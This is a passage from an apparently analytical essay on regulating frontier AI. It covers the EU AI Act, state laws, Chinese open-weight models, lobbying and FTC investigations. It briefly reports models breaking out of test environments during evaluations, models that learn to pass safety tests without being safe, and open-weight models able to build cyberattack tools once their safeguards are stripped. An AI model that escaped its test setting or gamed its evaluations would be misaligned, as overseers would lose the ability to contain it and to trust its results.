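A government agency can solve part of this problem because, unlike METR, it can have a legal right to documents, punish a company for false statements and keep trade secrets confidential, as bank supervisors do. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Even with full access, an inspector would have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, because nobody has one. A good score on a company's test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

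### Do the rules arrive before the models?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Developers' duties under that chapter took effect in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

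Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

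The EU kept these duties on schedule but postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated by its research service, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and produced their first relevant standard in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

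American states moved faster. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) could give the impression that it is already in force. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Main duties before harm | Main duty after an incident | Maximum fine |
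|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Documentation; risk reduction for the most advanced models | Report serious incidents, for the most advanced models | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No; from December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management and human oversight | Report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15m for most companies |
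| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report within 15 days | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; from 1 January 2027 | Register; publish a framework and model reports | Report within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |

Each of these laws requires some preparation before harm occurs, but the state laws let the developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may come to harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The evidence can then inform later laws.

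The value of this evidence depends partly on which incidents developers must report. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn in property damage. Reportable incidents also include loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1bn of damage, so a similar incident might not have to be reported. New York's public records law will not apply to the reports, people harmed cannot sue under the Act, and the first annual summary is not due until 2028.

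The fines are also small for the largest companies. At its reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1m about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would be about $2bn at that rate. A state lawsuit could hurt a company by producing documents and bad publicity, but the fine alone gives the company little reason to delay a valuable model.

New York is still building the organisation that will apply its AI law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes an enforcement unit that the attorney general announced on 17 November. Meanwhile, large developers were releasing new flagship models every few months.

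*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework applies to next year's model without amendment. But the developer writes the promises that the state enforces, so a company can comply easily by promising little.

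### Models that cross borders

A state can fine a company with offices and customers there, but it has much less influence over a model file that people download from abroad. In November 2026, Republicans Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

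The report is a political document. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release, says in its title that China is trying to get American companies "addicted", and some of the report's evidence comes from classified briefings that readers cannot check. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts in China who called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American firms. Both sides have an obvious interest in the argument, so the information the American companies supplied is more useful.

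Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one, so spending is a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models. Both companies control how they run the models, so US regulators have someone to inspect. The congressional committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

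*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take years and cost billions. They compared the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5bn to replace. That comparison seems overstated. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, which is expensive but doesn't involve replacing physical equipment. DoorDash itself would also pay for the switch, which makes much of this cost an ordinary business risk rather than an externality.

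The danger to outsiders is a stronger part of the chairmen's case. They cite an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already on a US export restriction list, could build complete cyberattack programs by itself. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Holding back the American model may have given defenders about five months to prepare. Anyone can now remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

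South Korea may already have suffered from this kind of release. Over a few days in late September and early October, attackers breached several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korea's regulators can order banks to improve their security but cannot withdraw the model.

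The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Restricting Chinese models would affect law-abiding companies but not criminals. Building up American ones could reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall an American open-weight model either.

An international agreement could apply to developers before they release anything. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so its members have authority over most of the leading developers. But the compact is only a proposal, and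 the G20 cannot enforce it. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so British law may have to wait for other countries to agree.

Large countries can act alone in the meantime. A foreign developer that wants paying European customers has to obey the AI Act, and the threat of losing that market can affect how it trains a model that people use everywhere. That threat gives the EU little influence over a developer that mainly wants people to download its model for free.

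### Lobbying, and rules that protect incumbents

Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100m each and save 100 million people $10 each. It would produce $1bn of benefits at a cost of $500m. Each developer has reason to spend up to $100m to stop it, but nobody will hire a lobbyist to save $10. A regulator may therefore hear far more from the developers than from the outsiders it is supposed to protect.

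Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators weakened SB 53 by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that his company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

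Calvin criticised Anthropic for sharing with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the break-ins by its models. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Even without campaign spending, a developer can influence legislators through what it tells them about its own accidents.

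Congress may still override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend for three years state and local rules on how companies develop models. A single national law would spare developers from following several sets of rules. But if the federal rules were weaker, the draft would remove protections in California and New York before anyone had learned much from them.

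Developers and their investors also spent money on the 2026 midterm elections. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that a new network of campaign groups, Leading the Future, had more than $100m in backing, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Anthropic later gave $20m to a group that favours AI safeguards. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and groups campaigning for safety had done well. Money does not guarantee victory when voters are paying attention, but it may achieve more when legislators settle the details of a bill, which few voters follow.

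Developers can also gain influence over regulators because they recruit from the same small group of people who understand both frontier models and public policy. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and a third expert has moved to the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Some movement of this kind is unavoidable, and California gains from it too, but an official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

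The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, so a company that asks for regulation may not be trying to protect the public. If frameworks and audits cost every developer $20m a year, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic but would take a tenth of the revenue of a rival that earns $200m. New York tries to avoid this by requiring registration and safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish model reports and report incidents. The exemption protects competition, but it gives a small company fewer duties even if its model is equally dangerous.

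Regulators may also block products that would do more good than harm, because people notice the victims of a product that an agency approved but seldom notice those who went without a product it blocked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, although others dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns, and launched a limited version nine months later. Europeans may have gained some privacy from the delay, but they went without a free product that many would have used.

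### What existing powers can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 without waiting for a new AI law, and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

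The FTC has long been able to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Much of this test resembles Coase's reasoning, because it considers both whether the victims could protect themselves and what society would lose if the practice stopped.

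The rule against deception works well with the new transparency laws, because when states require developers to publish more, federal investigators have more claims to check. If a developer publishes a false statement that its filters cover every conversation, the FTC can treat the statement as a violation without proving that anyone misused the model.

The FTC can therefore overcome a refusal that would stop METR. Subpoenas do not prove that a company broke the law, and the agency had announced no findings by early December. But the investigation may still change a developer's behaviour. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

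The FTC's test for unfairness concerns consumers, so it fits a customer misled by a chatbot better than a company attacked by a model during testing. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Like the liability that Shavell compared with regulation, this enforcement mostly punishes conduct that has already caused or threatened harm. By the time the agency obtains an order, the developer may have replaced the model.

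### How much would a stronger regulator prevent?

A capable agency with 200 specialists at $500,000 each and $100m for computing would cost $200m a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A small levy on the largest developers could pay for it. Some improvements need hardly any money. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states.

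Better staff and stronger powers would let an agency notice problems and act on them sooner. Suppose a model does damage at a steady rate for the $L$ months that people use it. A regulator acts after $T$ months and prevents a share $e$ of the damage from then on. The share of the total that it prevents is

$$e\left(1-\frac{T}{L}\right), \quad\text{or zero if } T \ge L.$$

The next table uses invented figures for a model that people use for 12 months.

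| Model | Months before the regulator acts | Share of later damage it can prevent | Share of total damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | 9 | 80% | 20% |
| Hosted by the developer | 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Open-weight | 3 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Open-weight | 0 | 10% | 10% |

For the hosted model, a better-funded agency that acts six months sooner prevents three times as much damage. For the open-weight model, even acting on the day of release prevents only 10% of the damage, because the agency can restrict law-abiding firms but cannot reach most of the copies. Stronger powers over domestic companies might raise that share somewhat, but could not raise it to 80% after the developer has published the weights.

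The formula also assumes that damage accumulates steadily. If a model helps someone start an epidemic in its first month, a regulator that acts in the third month has missed most of its chance to limit the harm. When the developer's own tests cause the harm, as in the break-ins of 2026, the damage may come before there is any release to regulate.

A regulator could still prevent such harm by setting rules for the tests, such as requiring someone other than the contractor that built a test environment to confirm that the environment has no internet connection. In Anthropic's case, this check would probably have taken a technician a few hours. But the developer would have to do this before starting the test, so the regulator would be preventing the harm upstream instead of correcting it afterwards.
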